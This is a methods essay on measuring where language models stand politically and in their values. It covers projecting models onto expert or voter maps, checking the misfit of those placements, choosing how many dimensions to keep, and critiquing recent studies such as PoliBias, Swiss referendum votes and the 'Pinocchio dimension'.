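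Only the models instructed to argue had a detectable effect, which was 10.6 percentage points larger than that of the other models. The other models had an estimated effect of −0.2 points, with a confidence interval that excludes the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. This result overturns the main finding of the earlier version, in which 1,500 people were about 5 points more likely to agree with a chatbot after an ordinary conversation with it.

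In this experiment, conversations ended on the side of the model's measured position 60% of the time when the model had instructions to argue for it, and 50% of the time when it didn't. Unless many of the remaining conversations ended on neither side, 50% is what we would expect by chance. A model's measured position on an issue would then indicate almost nothing about which way it leans when someone asks about that issue, and it would be unsurprising that such conversations didn't move anyone towards that position.

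## Projecting models onto maps drawn beforehand

When analysts scale a few dozen models together with nine justices, the models can largely determine what the axis measures. Projection prevents this by taking the axes from other data, usually people's answers, and placing the models on them afterwards. With an IRT model, the analyst keeps the item properties estimated from people and estimates only the new respondent's θ. Adding more models therefore doesn't change what the axis measures or anyone else's position on it.

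The catch is that projection gives every respondent a position, including one whose answers have little to do with the axes.

### Scoring keys

The simplest fixed map is a questionnaire with a scoring key. The best-known example in this field is the Political Compass, whose 62 statements give each respondent an economic and a social score. A typical key has the form

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₂x₆₂,

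where x is the answer to a statement and w is its weight on that axis. Answers in a two-parameter IRT model also have weights, but there the weight is the item's discrimination, which the analyst estimates from data. In a scoring key, the test's author chooses it.

Suppose a scoring key gives one conservative point for opposing lotteries and one for opposing abortion. If views on lotteries don't separate liberals from conservatives, an IRT model will estimate a discrimination near zero for the lottery question and give the answer almost no weight. The key will still give it the same weight as the answer on abortion.

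Whoever draws the map also decides where zero is, so the centre of the map needn't be the centre of any electorate. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, cites an audit in which 96.3% of models landed in the libertarian-left quarter of the Political Compass. That shows the models are alike, but we can't tell whether they are unusual without knowing where voters land. Barmettler also cites a comparison in which the Political Compass exaggerated models' bias relative to a measure grounded in political theory.

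A fixed key does make scores comparable over time, because the same answers always produce the same score, whoever else takes the test. The auditor would still have to hold the prompt and language constant, because either can change compass scores.

### From votes to experts' ratings

Researchers can also take the axes from experts. In the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, political scientists rate European parties on scales from 0 to 10. One scale runs from economic left to economic right. Another, called GAL–TAN, runs from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist.

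These experts haven't rated language models. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, therefore had models vote on real motions and estimated the ratings that their votes imply. Their benchmark, PoliBias, contains 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions, along with the votes of 15, nine and ten parties respectively. The procedure has five steps:

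1. Keep only the part of each motion that proposes an action, because the preamble often contains persuasive language.
2. Code each party's vote as 1 if it was for the motion and −1 if it was against. Abstentions in Spain count as 0.
3. Find weights that turn the parties' votes into their expert ratings.
4. Ask each model to vote on the same motions, at a temperature of 0, and code its votes in the same way.
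5. Apply the weights from step 3 to the model's votes.

Step 3 uses *partial least squares* (PLS), which, unlike PCA, uses the experts' ratings to find its components. For a single expert rating, PLS first weights each motion by the covariance between the parties' votes on it and the parties' ratings. On the economic axis, a motion that right-wing parties support and left-wing parties oppose gets a large positive weight, while a motion that splits the parties in a way unrelated to their economic ratings gets a weight near zero. Each party's weighted total is its score on the first component, and a straight line converts that score to the expert scale. Further components repeat the process on what the earlier ones left unexplained.

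#### Fitting on about ten parties

With nine parties and more than 10,000 motions, it is easy to find weights that reproduce the nine ratings exactly, and it would be just as easy if the ratings were random numbers. A close fit to the parties used in step 3 is therefore worthless as evidence.

Chen and colleagues used leave-one-out validation instead. They removed one party, fitted the weights to the others, predicted the missing party's ratings, and repeated this for each party. The predictions recovered between 81% and 97% of the variance in the ratings. Ridge regression, another method for data with many more columns than rows, put the models in similar places.

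This is good evidence that votes can predict where experts would put another party, but weaker evidence about language models. A left-out party usually has allies still in the data, and it votes for reasons similar to theirs. Nine parties that vote for or against can split in only 512 ways, so on average more than 20 Norwegian motions share each possible split. PLS gives motions with identical splits identical weights, even if one is about immigration and the other about fishing. A language model might support one and reject the other for reasons that no party in the data has.

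#### Where the models landed

In the Netherlands, the models scored about 4 to 6 on the economic axis, which is centre-left in that party system. They scored 5 to 6 on the cultural axis, close to the Christian Democrats and far from the progressive parties, which score 1 to 2. In Norway they were closer to the progressive parties. In Spain they fell between the moderate left and the centre, nearest to the Socialists and two Catalan nationalist parties.

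Chen and colleagues also counted how often each model voted with each party, and they think the results confirm the map. In the Netherlands, however, the counts match the map poorly. The models agreed most with left-wing parties such as the Socialist Party, the Party for the Animals and the green–labour alliance, but the last two are far from the models on the map's cultural axis.

Inconsistent voting could explain the discrepancy. If a model votes with a left-wing party on a random 75% of motions and against it on the rest, its expected vote on each motion is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 times the party's vote, since votes are 1 or −1. A position on this map is a weighted sum of votes plus a constant, so on average the model lands halfway between the party and the average position of a model that voted by coin toss. If the party is at 1 and coin-toss voting averages 6, the model will average 3.5. It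 would look moderate, although its only consistent tendency is to vote with the left. The models in the study were all small or old by 2026, including Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so some erratic voting is likely.

The Spanish models formed a nearly straight diagonal line, which might also be an artefact. Models that ignored the motions and differed only in how often they voted "for" would form a line, because both coordinates would change in proportion to the share of "for" votes. Any set of voters would also form a line if the fit used a single PLS component, because both coordinates would then depend on one number.

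A simple check is to project three artificial respondents: one that always votes for, one that always votes against, and one that votes by coin toss. If the real models lie along the line between the first two, their positions may mostly reflect their tendency to say yes.

The positions also come from motions without a named sponsor. When Chen and colleagues attributed the same motions to different parties, most models became less likely to support them if the named party was right-wing. This effect was strong for GPT-4o mini in all three countries. Naming sponsors could therefore change the map considerably, which also matters for the earlier suggestion of telling models who sponsored a bill in Congress.

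### Placing models among people by their values

Some researchers map broad values instead of party politics. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, distinguishes ten values by the goal that each one expresses:

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and excitement) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (personal success), power (status and control) |
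| Conservation | Security, conformity (restraint of impulses that would upset others), tradition |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people close to you), universalism (the welfare of all people and nature) |

The tenth value, hedonism, shares elements of openness and self-enhancement. The values form a circle in which neighbours are compatible and opposites tend to conflict. For example, seeking novelty makes it harder to preserve old customs. Openness is opposite conservation and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence, so two axes can summarise the circle. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from 67 nations.

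This theory focuses on how important a value is relative to a person's other values. In one experiment, students could give up a little money so that an anonymous partner would receive more. Of those who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% did so, compared with only 35% to 43% in the other three groups, including students who rated both values high.

The German social-science institute GESIS recommends *centring* the scores before comparing people, which means subtracting each person's average rating from their rating of each value. Otherwise, someone who calls everything "very important" appears to hold every value more strongly than someone who rarely gives high ratings.

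#### The key and the distances

Zhang and colleagues used 242 questions from the World Values Survey to place models among people. The survey wasn't designed to measure Schwartz's ten values, so they needed a key matching each question to the values it reflects. Five language models made this key by majority vote.

In at least one odd entry, all five models assigned a question about the importance of friends to both stimulation and conformity, which are on opposite sides of the circle. Benevolence seems a better match than either. As with the Political Compass, errors in the key carry over to positions on the map.

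On the published map, most leading models cluster at the edge of the cloud of human points or just outside it. The distances in the original ten dimensions are better evidence than the map. The 12 closed models listed are on average 0.984 from the average person, and the ten open ones are 0.752 away, compared with a human baseline of 0.527. Individual models vary a lot, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.505, Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.608, and Tencent's small Hunyuan 7B at 0.410, below the human baseline.

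But Zhang and colleagues don't centre the scores. Suppose a model has exactly the average person's priorities but scores 0.3 higher on every value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its distance from the average person is then

√(10 × 0.3²) = 0.95,

almost as large as the average for the closed models. After centring, it would be zero. Some of the reported distance may therefore come from a habit of giving strong answers. Recomputing the distances with centred scores would show how much.

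The study also sorts people into five types and finds the type nearest to each model. Nine of the 12 closed models are nearest to the "Dynamic Challenger", which combines high stimulation, power and self-direction and is the rarest type, at 10.5% of people. The nearest type can still be a poor match. For example, none of those nine models has power among its three highest values.

#### Why the picture can't be measured with a ruler

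The map comes from UMAP, a program that compresses many dimensions into two. It links each point to its nearest neighbours in the full space, then arranges the points so that linked ones are close together on the page. *On UMAP's True Loss Function* (Damrich and Hamprecht, 2021) showed that the program is in effect optimized to reproduce similarities that encode only which points are linked.

If three tight groups of points lie at 0, 1 and 100 on a line, and each point is linked only to its nearest neighbours, all in its own group, then no links connect the groups. The links would be the same with groups at 0, 50 and 100, so they don't show which gap is larger.

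Even the small-scale arrangement may be unreliable. Topos Institute's *Understanding UMAP* (2024) quotes the computational biologist Lior Pachter, whose tests with Tara Chari found that UMAP distorts distances and both local and global structure. Simply Statistics' *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers* (2024) argues that the algorithm probably produced the curved gaps that separated racial groups into distinct clusters in a genetics plot.

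This is a problem for several findings by Zhang and colleagues, who use the two-dimensional picture to measure each model's spread and how far a model moves when it reasons before answering or receives further training. They describe the closed models as the most tightly packed, but by their own measure the open models have less spread on average (0.110, against 0.159 for the closed models).

In the full ten dimensions, about half of the models listed vary less than the population of any country. However, a model's spread comes from one respondent answering under 625 prompts, while a country's comes from many people. One Norwegian, asked the same questions in 625 situations, would probably also vary less than Norway does. It would be fairer to compare the differences between models with the differences between people.

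### A questionnaire and a ballot

A model's position can also depend on which items the analyst uses, even when the country and the reference parties stay the same. Barmettler first placed 66 models on a map of the Swiss parliament. The axes came from a PCA of 184 members' answers to 67 questions in Smartvote, an online questionnaire that candidates fill in before elections. The models formed a tight group to the left of the average member, nearest to the Green Liberals and the Centre party. They differed less from one another on the main axis than the members of most parties did. Chinese and Western models had similar positions.

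Next, leading models voted on 48 national referenda held between 2021 and 2026, based on a short official summary of each proposal. Eight models answered often enough to analyse. For each one, Barmettler calculated the correlation between the parties' left-to-right order and the model's agreement with them. A value of −1 means agreement falls steadily from left to right. The average was −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referenda, where most models agreed with the Centre party more than with any other. Models further left on the questionnaire didn't reliably side with the left on the referenda (a correlation of −0.25), but eight models are too few to rule out a link.

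Barmettler suggests that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when a proposal involves concrete trade-offs. Because left-wing parties more often recommend change, caution would look like a move to the right. Grok and Mistral fit this explanation well. Grok voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals and Mistral on eight, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

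I find the explanation less convincing for the other models. Smartvote's questions are not very abstract. One is whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, which could easily appear on a ballot. The motions in PoliBias are real proposals too, yet the models there agreed most with the left. The older models, the countries or the lack of costs in many motions could explain the difference, but the result still counts against the prediction that concrete proposals will shift models to the right everywhere.

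Memory could also account for some of the shift. GPT-5.4 matched the popular result on 47 of the 48 referenda, many of which were probably in its training data. Barmettler argues that even perfect memory of the results couldn't explain the models' new pattern of agreement with the parties. But a model that always repeated the result would agree with each party as often as that party won, and parties near the centre tend to win more Swiss referenda than those at either end. Models did about as well on referenda held after their release, which is evidence against memorisation, but for some models that comparison includes only eight referenda.

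Whatever the cause, "centre-left in Switzerland" is an incomplete description of these models unless it names the instrument used to place them. Auditors should use a second instrument if they can.

### Checking what the axes leave out

The two axes of the Smartvote map account for 66.8% of the variance in the members' answers. They could account for a smaller share of the variance in language models' answers, because PCA fitted the axes to the members' answers.

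An analyst can recover this missing part by predicting a model's answers from its position and finding the difference between each actual answer and the predicted one, called the *residual*. Projection uses the answers to find a position and then discards the residuals.

Suppose an analyst has already fitted an axis to voters' answers on six proposals, and yes is the conservative answer to all of them. Each item has a discrimination of 2, and the cutpoints are −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Two models each say yes to three proposals. Because the discriminations are equal, only the number of yeses matters, and both models get a position of exactly 0. The squared residuals in this table are (x − p)² / p(1 − p), where x is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and p is the predicted probability of yes:

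| Proposal | Predicted probability of yes | Model A | Squared residual | Model B | Squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the army at its present size | 0.95 | Yes | 0.05 | Yes | 0.05 |
| Lengthen prison sentences | 0.88 | Yes | 0.14 | No | 7.4 |
| Cut immigration | 0.73 | Yes | 0.37 | No | 2.7 |
| Cut income tax | 0.27 | No | 0.37 | No | 0.37 |
| Restrict abortion | 0.12 | No | 0.14 | Yes | 7.4 |
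| Leave the climate treaty | 0.05 | No | 0.05 | Yes | 20.1 |
| Average | | | 0.18 | | 6.3 |

Dividing by p(1 − p) makes an unexpected answer count for more when the prediction was confident. If a respondent's answers follow the scaling model, the expected value is 1. Model A's value is well below 1 because it gave the more likely answer every time, while Model B's is far above 1. At position 0, Model A's answers are about 3,000 times as probable as Model B's. Among voters whose answers follow the scaling model and who say yes three times, about one in 1,000 would give answers as improbable as Model B's.

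A position of 0 is a fair summary of Model A. It is misleading for Model B, whose answers favor restricting abortion and leaving the climate treaty but are liberal on prisons and immigration.

The same check works for maps made with PCA. The analyst predicts each of the model's answers from its position, adds up the squared errors, and compares the total with the totals for the people on the map. If the model's total is larger than those of 99% of the people, its point should carry a warning label. With PLS, the analyst should compare the model with parties left out of the fit, because the weights will fit the included parties too well. The check requires human answers to the same test, since a scoring key alone doesn't predict individual answers.

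The individual residuals can then help explain the misfit. If a model rejects both progressive and conservative proposals more often than predicted, as Grok probably would on the Swiss referenda, it may tend to oppose change in general. If many models have large residuals on the same few items, the map may need another axis.

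## How many dimensions are needed

An extra axis can't make a map fit the existing answers worse, because the analyst could always put every system at the same point on it. In practice it improves the fit slightly, because it picks up some of the remaining disagreement, whether real or accidental. A good fit therefore doesn't show how many axes a map needs. Researchers use several stopping rules to decide, and these often give different numbers of axes for the same data.

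### Rules for when to stop

Two of the rules start from PCA. If an analyst standardises 20 items to a variance of 1 each, the total variance is 20, and PCA divides it among the components. A component's variance is its *eigenvalue*, written λ. A component with an eigenvalue of 6 accounts for 30% of the total, as much as six of the items.

A *scree plot* shows the eigenvalues from largest to smallest. It is named after scree, the loose stones at the foot of a cliff. The analyst keeps the components on the steep part of the plot, the cliff, and drops those on the gentle slope below it. With eigenvalues of 6, 2.5, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, most people would keep two. Many real plots have no clear bend, so analysts can disagree about how many components to keep.

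*Parallel analysis* replaces this judgement with a benchmark. The analyst fills a table of the same size with random numbers, runs PCA on it, and repeats this a few hundred times. The analyst then keeps a component of the real data if its eigenvalue is larger than 95% of the random eigenvalues at the same rank. The benchmark is needed because some columns of random numbers are correlated by chance, and PCA produces components from those correlations.

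*Proportional reduction in error* counts wrong predictions instead of variance:

PRE = (errors from guessing the majority answer − errors with the axes) / errors from guessing the majority answer.

Adding Eli to the four invented people from the start gives 25 answers. Guessing the majority answer to each proposal gets nine of them wrong, and a single axis gets two wrong, so PRE is 7/9, or 0.78. A second axis raises PRE to 1. The single axis is 92% accurate, but guessing the majority is already 64% accurate. PRE corrects for this baseline, which is especially useful for language models because they agree so often. If 95% of models reject a statement, an axis that predicts 95% of the answers to it is no more accurate than guessing that every model rejects it.

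PRE still tends to rise with every added axis if the analyst computes it on the same answers used to fit the map. To avoid this, the analyst can hide some cells of the response matrix, fit the scaling model to the rest, and predict the hidden cells. A real axis improves these predictions, while an accidental one doesn't and may make them worse.

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, used this test on Community Notes, the system in which users of the social network X rate corrections to other people's posts. X places raters and notes on a single axis and publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the system's basic model with different numbers of axes, hiding 2% of some 56 million ratings:

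| Axes | Error on hidden ratings | Reduction in error from the last axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3771 | |
| 1 | 0.3085 | 18% |
| 2 | 0.2899 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.2892 | 0.3% |

The second axis clearly improves the predictions, but the third barely does. The variance shares would have been misleading here, because the three axes had nearly equal shares of 36%, 33% and 31%. When the researchers shuffled the ratings at random and fitted two axes, each accounted for half of the variance, even though neither improved the predictions at all.

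This test needs an adjustment for language models. If an analyst hides one of a model's answers but keeps those of four closely related models from the same company, an axis that only separates that company's models from the rest will help predict the hidden answer. A stricter version would estimate the item properties without any models from that family, place each of the family's models using half of its answers, and predict the other half. Andreou and Sirivianos held out topics in a similar way. They estimated raters' positions from notes on eight topics and found that the second axis still helped predict the same people's ratings of notes about COVID and Ukraine.

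### The effective number of dimensions

The rules above all return a whole number. The *effective number of dimensions*, also called the participation ratio, instead weights each component by its variance:

effective number = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

Suppose five components have variance shares of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The shares add up to 1, so the numerator is 1. Their squares add up to 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.32, and 1/0.32 is about 3.1. Five equal shares of 0.2 would give exactly 5, and a single component with all the variance would give 1.

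Another common approach is to count the components needed to reach some percentage of the variance. In this example, two components reach 70%, three reach 80% and four reach 90%. The analyst chooses the percentage, so counts based on different percentages aren't comparable.

The effective number doesn't require a cut-off, but it doesn't separate structure from noise. Independent random answers to 15 questions from thousands of people give an effective number close to 15, so a high value can come from a population with many distinct opinions or from one that answers carelessly. Like PCA in general, it can also overstate the number of dimensions in yes/no answers. For example, the original staircase of four people has an effective number of 1.8, although one axis reproduces it perfectly.

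### Why the count depends on the sample

Dimensions describe how a particular set of respondents differ on a particular set of items. Suppose answers to economic items are perfectly correlated with one another, answers to social items are too, and the two sets are uncorrelated. With ten items of each kind, the eigenvalues are 10 and 10, and the effective number of dimensions is 2. With 18 economic items and two social ones, it falls to 400/328, or about 1.2, even though the respondents' views haven't changed.

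The choice of respondents has a similar effect. If the analyst keeps ten items of each kind but samples people whose economic and social positions correlate at 0.9, the eigenvalues become 19 and 1, and the effective number of dimensions is 1.1. Including more people like Eli would lower the correlation and raise that number.

One axis can fit legislators' votes well even if the legislators differ on several underlying issues. Andreou and Sirivianos cite Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), who demonstrated that this can happen because strongly polarised parties vote as blocs. For example, if two equal parties oppose each other on every bill and their members follow the party line 95% of the time, one axis predicts about 95% of the votes, for a PRE of about 0.9. This holds however varied the members' private views on taxes, abortion and war are, since those views can only show up in the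 remaining 5% of votes.

Language models could produce the same illusion. If companies train their models to have similar habits, such as caution or agreeableness, one of these habits can make answers on many unrelated topics correlate. A single axis would then describe the habit well but provide little information about how the models weigh one value against another.

#### A few dozen models

The number of respondents also puts a hard limit on the count. Two points always lie on a line and three on a plane, so *n* respondents can't differ on more than *n* − 1 dimensions. Noise makes the practical limit much lower. For *n* respondents answering *p* standardised items at random, the largest eigenvalue is roughly (1 + √(*p*/*n*))². With 60 items, that gives:

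| Independent respondents | Largest eigenvalue from random answers | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 3% |
| 100 | 3.1 | 5% |
| 40 | 4.9 | 8% |
| 10 | 11.9 | 20% |

The last row applies to many studies. In the earlier example, 40 models from eight companies carried about as much information as nine or ten independent respondents, so an axis would need to explain around a fifth of the variance to stand out from chance. If a map's components explained 40%, 12% and 8% of the variance, there would be good evidence for its first axis and hardly any for the other two.

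### One component across 45 questionnaires

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) made the broadest attempt to find the dimensions on which models differ. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires designed for people, on subjects such as personality, anxiety, moral values, authoritarianism and well-being. Each request contained one item and asked for a single number, without specifying who the respondent was.

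The researchers first reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, using the main factor in the models' own answers instead of the official scoring key. They then standardised the scores and ran PCA on the table of 50 models by 45 questionnaires. The first three components accounted for 47.1%, 12.0% and 6.8% of the variance, and the first five together accounted for 74.0%. Thirty-two of the 45 scores had absolute correlations above 0.5 with the first component, including those for empathy, mindfulness and difficulty in regulating emotions.

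The stopping rules give different answers for this table. Random numbers in a table of the same size would give components of about 8%, 7% and 6.5% of the variance, so parallel analysis would keep the first two components, with the third borderline. The effective number of dimensions is about 4, and explaining 80% of the variance would take more than five components. The 50 models also come from only 16 developers, so they may not count as 50 independent respondents. If they were equivalent to 20, chance alone could produce a component of about 14%, which would put the second component in doubt as well, though the first would hold up under almost any correction.

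The 47.1% is a share of the variance in summary scores. Each questionnaire's main factor typically accounts for about 30% of the variance in its answers. If the shared component affects answers only through those factors, its share of the variance in the raw answers is closer to 15%. It therefore doesn't follow that models are simpler than the American voters on the earlier map, for whom the first component accounted for 32% of the variance in raw answers.

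A few dozen models are too few to establish how many dimensions some of the individual questionnaires need. Only two models answered every item of a questionnaire about coping with stress, so its first component explained 100% of the variance, as it must with two respondents. On a 100-item personality inventory, which 31 models completed, the parallel analysis retained 30 components, the most that 31 respondents allow. Neither result weakens the main finding much, because that finding uses only one score per questionnaire.

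#### What the component measures

Plisiecki and colleagues nicknamed the component the "Pinocchio dimension" because they think it partly reflects how readily a model claims to have experiences, and they offer three kinds of evidence for this.

The researchers first looked at the wording of the items. Models with high scores on the component tended to give higher numbers on items close in meaning to words for bodily symptoms and distress, such as dizziness, trembling and grief. But meaning predicted only about 7% of the variation in how items related to the component, even on the items they had used to find the pattern.

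They also asked the models to answer as a typical human. A model that denies having feelings can still say what a person would feel, so disagreement about inner experience should shrink. Disagreement fell sharply on items about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy, but it also fell sharply on some items about persistence and dress. The component correlated at 0.86 with a score that gave more weight to items where disagreement fell more. Part of that correlation is built in, since both measures use the same answers, and the new prompt reduced disagreement by about 61% overall.

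The ratings by people are more informative. Three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties, and 289 of those items could be matched to the models' answers. In a regression with all six properties, items about inner life had a positive association with the component (0.23), and items that would make a person look good had a stronger negative one (−0.41). The other four properties had no clear association. So a high-scoring model tends to accept statements that attribute feelings to it and make it look bad, while a low-scoring model tends to deny inner experience and present itself favourably. Together, the six properties explained only 22% of the variation between items.

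A few items seem to contradict this interpretation, possibly only because of how the answers were coded. "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit" is about inner experience, yet it has a correlation of −0.70 with the component. Seven of the ten most negative items, including this one, come from the same questionnaire, whose standard scale runs from 1 for "very true" to 4 for "very false". If the analysis kept that coding, models that scored high on the component agreed that criticism hurts, and the component's true association with inner experience is probably stronger than reported.

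Models from the same developer can score very differently on this component. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of any model. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that later training creates the dimension by making models agreeable while discouraging them from posing as human. But they point out that such large gaps within one company make a deliberate policy unlikely.

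An analyst could mistake a general habit of answering for a value. A model that refuses to say it cares about anything may be placed far from one that answers as if it does, even if both would give a user the same advice. To check for this, the analyst can include some items about inner experience and see whether the answers correlate with positions on the main axis.

### Five factors from the models' own text

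Questionnaires written for people may miss values that matter more for models. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore started from text that models had written. One language model extracted statements that expressed a value, another named the values behind them, and the researchers removed near-duplicates. A third model then scored how strongly the text from each of 693 subjects supported each value. Each subject was one of 33 models under one of 21 prompts that steered it towards particular values.

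PCA on these scores led to five factors:

| Factor | Some of its values | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | 0.96 |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure | 0.92 |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility | 0.84 |
| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, proactivity | 0.76 |
| Rationality | Objectivity, evidence, logic | 0.72 |

The reliability figure is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the values within a factor vary together. All five factors exceed the usual minimum of 0.7, but that isn't strong evidence that five is the right number, because Ye and colleagues had removed values that didn't fit clearly into a factor. The scoring could also create some of the agreement, since a language model that finds equity in a text will probably find equality there too, however the text's author tends to behave.

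The five factors are also not independent. Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality correlate positively with one another and negatively with risk-taking, so these four may reflect a broader contrast between caution and daring. The effective sample is also smaller than 693, because the subjects include the same models under different prompts. If one model's scores correlate at 0.3 across prompts, the 693 subjects provide about as much information as 100 independent ones.

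Ye and colleagues compared their five-factor system with Schwartz's values on data they hadn't used to build it. On the comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.9, their system scored 0.68, Schwartz's four broad groups 0.56, and his ten separate values 0.23. On a standard measure of misfit, their system did slightly worse than both (0.12, against 0.10 and 0.11). By the usual standards, none of the three systems fits the data well.

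The five factors did better at predicting safety. Given two models, a simple classifier using the five scores picked the one with the better result on a safety benchmark 87% of the time, compared with 81% using Schwartz's four groups and 74% using the ten values. The margins of error are wide, at 9 to 16 points, but ten dimensions predicted safety less well than four or five.

### When a model hardly varies

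Ranking tasks remove one source of false dimensions. In a *Q-sort*, each respondent arranges the same statements from most to least important, with a fixed number of places at each level. No respondent can rate everything highly, so a general tendency to agree can't appear as a dimension.

In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people and 12 models sort 140 moral statements into nine levels. Using parallel analysis and a scree plot, they found three shared outlooks among the people, which they named empathic protection (the best description of 22 people), civic decency (eight), and liberty and accountability (five). Removing any one person hardly changed the outlooks, though one based on five people could easily look different in another sample.

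Zheng and colleagues then tried to estimate a three-dimensional structure for each model separately. They had each model sort the statements ten times at each of two temperatures, ran PCA on each set of ten sorts, and compared the result with the human structure. This failed in five of the 24 cases. Two Qwen models, for instance, produced the same order every time, so there was no variation for PCA to analyse. The researchers rightly treat these cases as undefined instead of giving them a low score.

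The same difficulty affects the cases that did produce a result. The method derives human dimensions from differences between people, but a model's dimensions from differences between its own repeated answers. A model that always gave the ranking typical of empathic protection would therefore show no structure, even though it shared the priorities of the largest group of people. Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly this consistent. Its sorts at a temperature of 0 correlated at 0.997 with one another, so its structure depended on the few statements that changed position between sorts.

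The low similarity scores (at most 0.38, where 1 is a perfect match) are therefore weak evidence that models organise their values differently from people. An analysis closer to the human one would average each model's sorts, then look for outlooks shared across many models. Twelve models, in four families of three, would be too few to find more than one or two shared outlooks.

### Two comparisons with people

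Two studies report that people's answers have more dimensions than models' answers. They measure different things, and neither supports a general claim that models have fewer values.

#### Who owns the rabbit?

In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared disagreement among models with disagreement among people. They wrote 42 scenarios with competing claims to an object. In one, A gives B some wild grass and B weaves it into a rabbit. The respondents were 108 people in China and 24 model configurations, which answered five times each. They divided 100 points among the claimants according to how much the object belonged to each.

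Xiao and colleagues ran PCA separately on people and models. They needed 18 components to explain 80% of the variance among people and 14 among models. A single axis doesn't come close to describing either group. The first three components explain only 29% of the human variance, so people's views on one topic evidently don't predict much about their views on another.

The gap of four components may come from the difference in sample size. The models supplied 120 rows, but these came from only 24 configurations, which can differ from one another on at most 23 dimensions. Any further dimensions must come from variation between runs. The 108 people could differ on all 55 dimensions of the space of possible answers. Repeating the analysis on random groups of 24 people would show how much of the gap, if any, remains.

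Other results from the study are firmer. Along the 18 human components, the models had a third as much variance as the people. People split into distinct camps on 14 scenarios and models on five, but no scenario split both groups this way. Even an equal number of components would therefore not have meant that models and people disagree about the same things.

#### One model playing thousands of people

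Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, asked how much variety a single model can portray. They described each of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents to a model using 31 attributes, such as country, age, income and personal values. The model then answered 15 attitude questions as that person, on subjects such as trust, immigration, climate change and religion.

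Among the 12,442 cases with complete answers, the effective number of dimensions was 9.67 for the real people, 5.03 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. The figures barely changed when the researchers applied survey weights or excluded people with missing attributes. Sample size can't explain the gap between the people and the models, because each model played the same people who had answered the survey.

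For 15 standardised questions, the effective number depends only on the correlations between answers:

effective number = 15 / (1 + 14*r*²),

where *r*² is the average squared correlation between two different questions. The reported values correspond to a typical correlation of about 0.20 for people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini. A simulated person's answer on one subject gives away much more about their answer on another.

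Suchecki and Florès offer a plausible reason. The models relied heavily on a few personal values in the description, and using the same few cues for many questions makes the answers correlate. If a person was said to value equal treatment, for example, GPT-5-mini used that to answer questions on both income differences and immigration. The 31 attributes explained 19% of the variance in real people's answers but about 70% in each model's.

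However, some of the gap must come from noise in the human answers. People misread questions and change their minds, which weakens the correlations and raises the effective number. Suchecki and Florès consider such errors when comparing how predictable the answers are, but treat dimensionality separately. If 70% of the variance in human answers to each question were stable, the typical correlation without noise would be 0.20/0.7, or 0.28, and the effective number would fall from 9.7 to about 7. If only 53% were stable, the effective number would match Gemini's. Real people probably have more varied combinations of opinions than these simulated ones, but "nearly ten against five" overstates the difference.

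This finding concerns how a model portrays a population, so it doesn't establish how many axes a map of different models needs. But using simulated voters to fill in a map of real voters would make politics look more one-dimensional than it is.

### Dimensions inside the network

Researchers can count dimensions in a model's activations too. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told three open models to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard or a swarm. They averaged each model's activations while it answered as a given character to get a direction for that character, then ran PCA on the directions. They kept full and partial role-play separate, so one character could give two directions, and each model had between 377 and 463 in total. To reach 70% of the variance, Gemma 2 27B needed four components, Qwen 3 32B needed eight and Llama 3.3 70B needed 19.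 For character traits instead of roles, the same models needed four, four and seven components, respectively.

Llama needed 19 dimensions for roles but only seven for traits, although the network was the same. The main axis was much more consistent than the number of dimensions. In all three models, it ran from fantastical characters to ones that resemble the usual helpful assistant, and the roles' positions along it correlated at more than 0.92 between models. By the third component, though, Gemma's axis had almost nothing in common with those of the other two models.

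These components separate characters that one model can play, not the values of different models. They also account for only 19% to 34% of the variance in the network's activations during ordinary chats. This axis somewhat resembles the one Plisiecki and colleagues found, since both seem to involve how far a model answers as an AI assistant. Measuring both in the same models would show whether they are connected.

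### Choosing a number for a purpose

The counts in these studies range from one to 19, mostly because the studies count different things. The right number depends on what the analyst wants to do with it:

| Purpose | Number to use |
|---|---|
| Draw a map of where models stand | As many axes as improve predictions of hidden answers, with related models held out together |
| Check whether one habit runs through many questionnaires | The size of the first component, compared with random data |
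| Compare the variety of answers in two groups | The effective number, with the same items, equally many independent respondents and an allowance for noise |
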